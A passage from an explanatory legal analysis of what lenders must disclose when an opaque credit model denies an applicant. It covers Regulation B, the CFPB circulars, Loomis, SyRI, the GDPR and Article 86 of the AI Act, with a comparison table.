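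The bank does not have to tell her any of the numbers. According to the commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, and listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The method also assumes that each factor has its own points, as in an additive model. The commentary allows other methods that give substantially similar results, but a model with many interactions between factors may have no separate points to compare.

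The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in Circular 2022-03 that a lender must give specific and accurate reasons even if its algorithm is too complex to understand. The circular added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. Circular 2023-03 said that lenders can't just tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form. For example, if an algorithm rejects someone because of their profession, "insufficient income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

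The bureau has since become less demanding, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents. But circulars only interpret the law, so even if a lender may now disregard these two, the Act and the regulation still require specific reasons. The bureau's 2026 rule on disparate impact concerns a different part of Regulation B.

### What an opaque model with three features would still owe

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a model that nobody can follow but keeps the same three approved features. The table shows what each source of law would require beyond the list of features. *Loomis* and SyRI did not concern private lenders, so their rows apply the courts' reasoning by analogy.

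| Source | Kind of transparency | What the bank would still owe |
|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | Inputs, for a score that does not decide the case | The recorded values, warnings about the score, and independent reasons for the decision |
| SyRI judgment | Enough of both for people to verify the system | A way to check the model, or safeguards that make up for its secrecy |
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Reasoning in the person's own case | A short, faithful explanation, possibly showing how different data would change the result |
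| AI Act, Article 86 | Reasoning in outline | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Regulation B | Reasoning in the person's own case, limited to the main factors | The specific features that counted most against the applicant |

None of the three laws in the table bans opaque models from lending or entitles the applicant to the whole rule. Input control makes the laws' duties easier to meet, because with only three features the bank can test its model thoroughly and check any reason it gives. But the bank still has to work out how the model used her income, debts and default.
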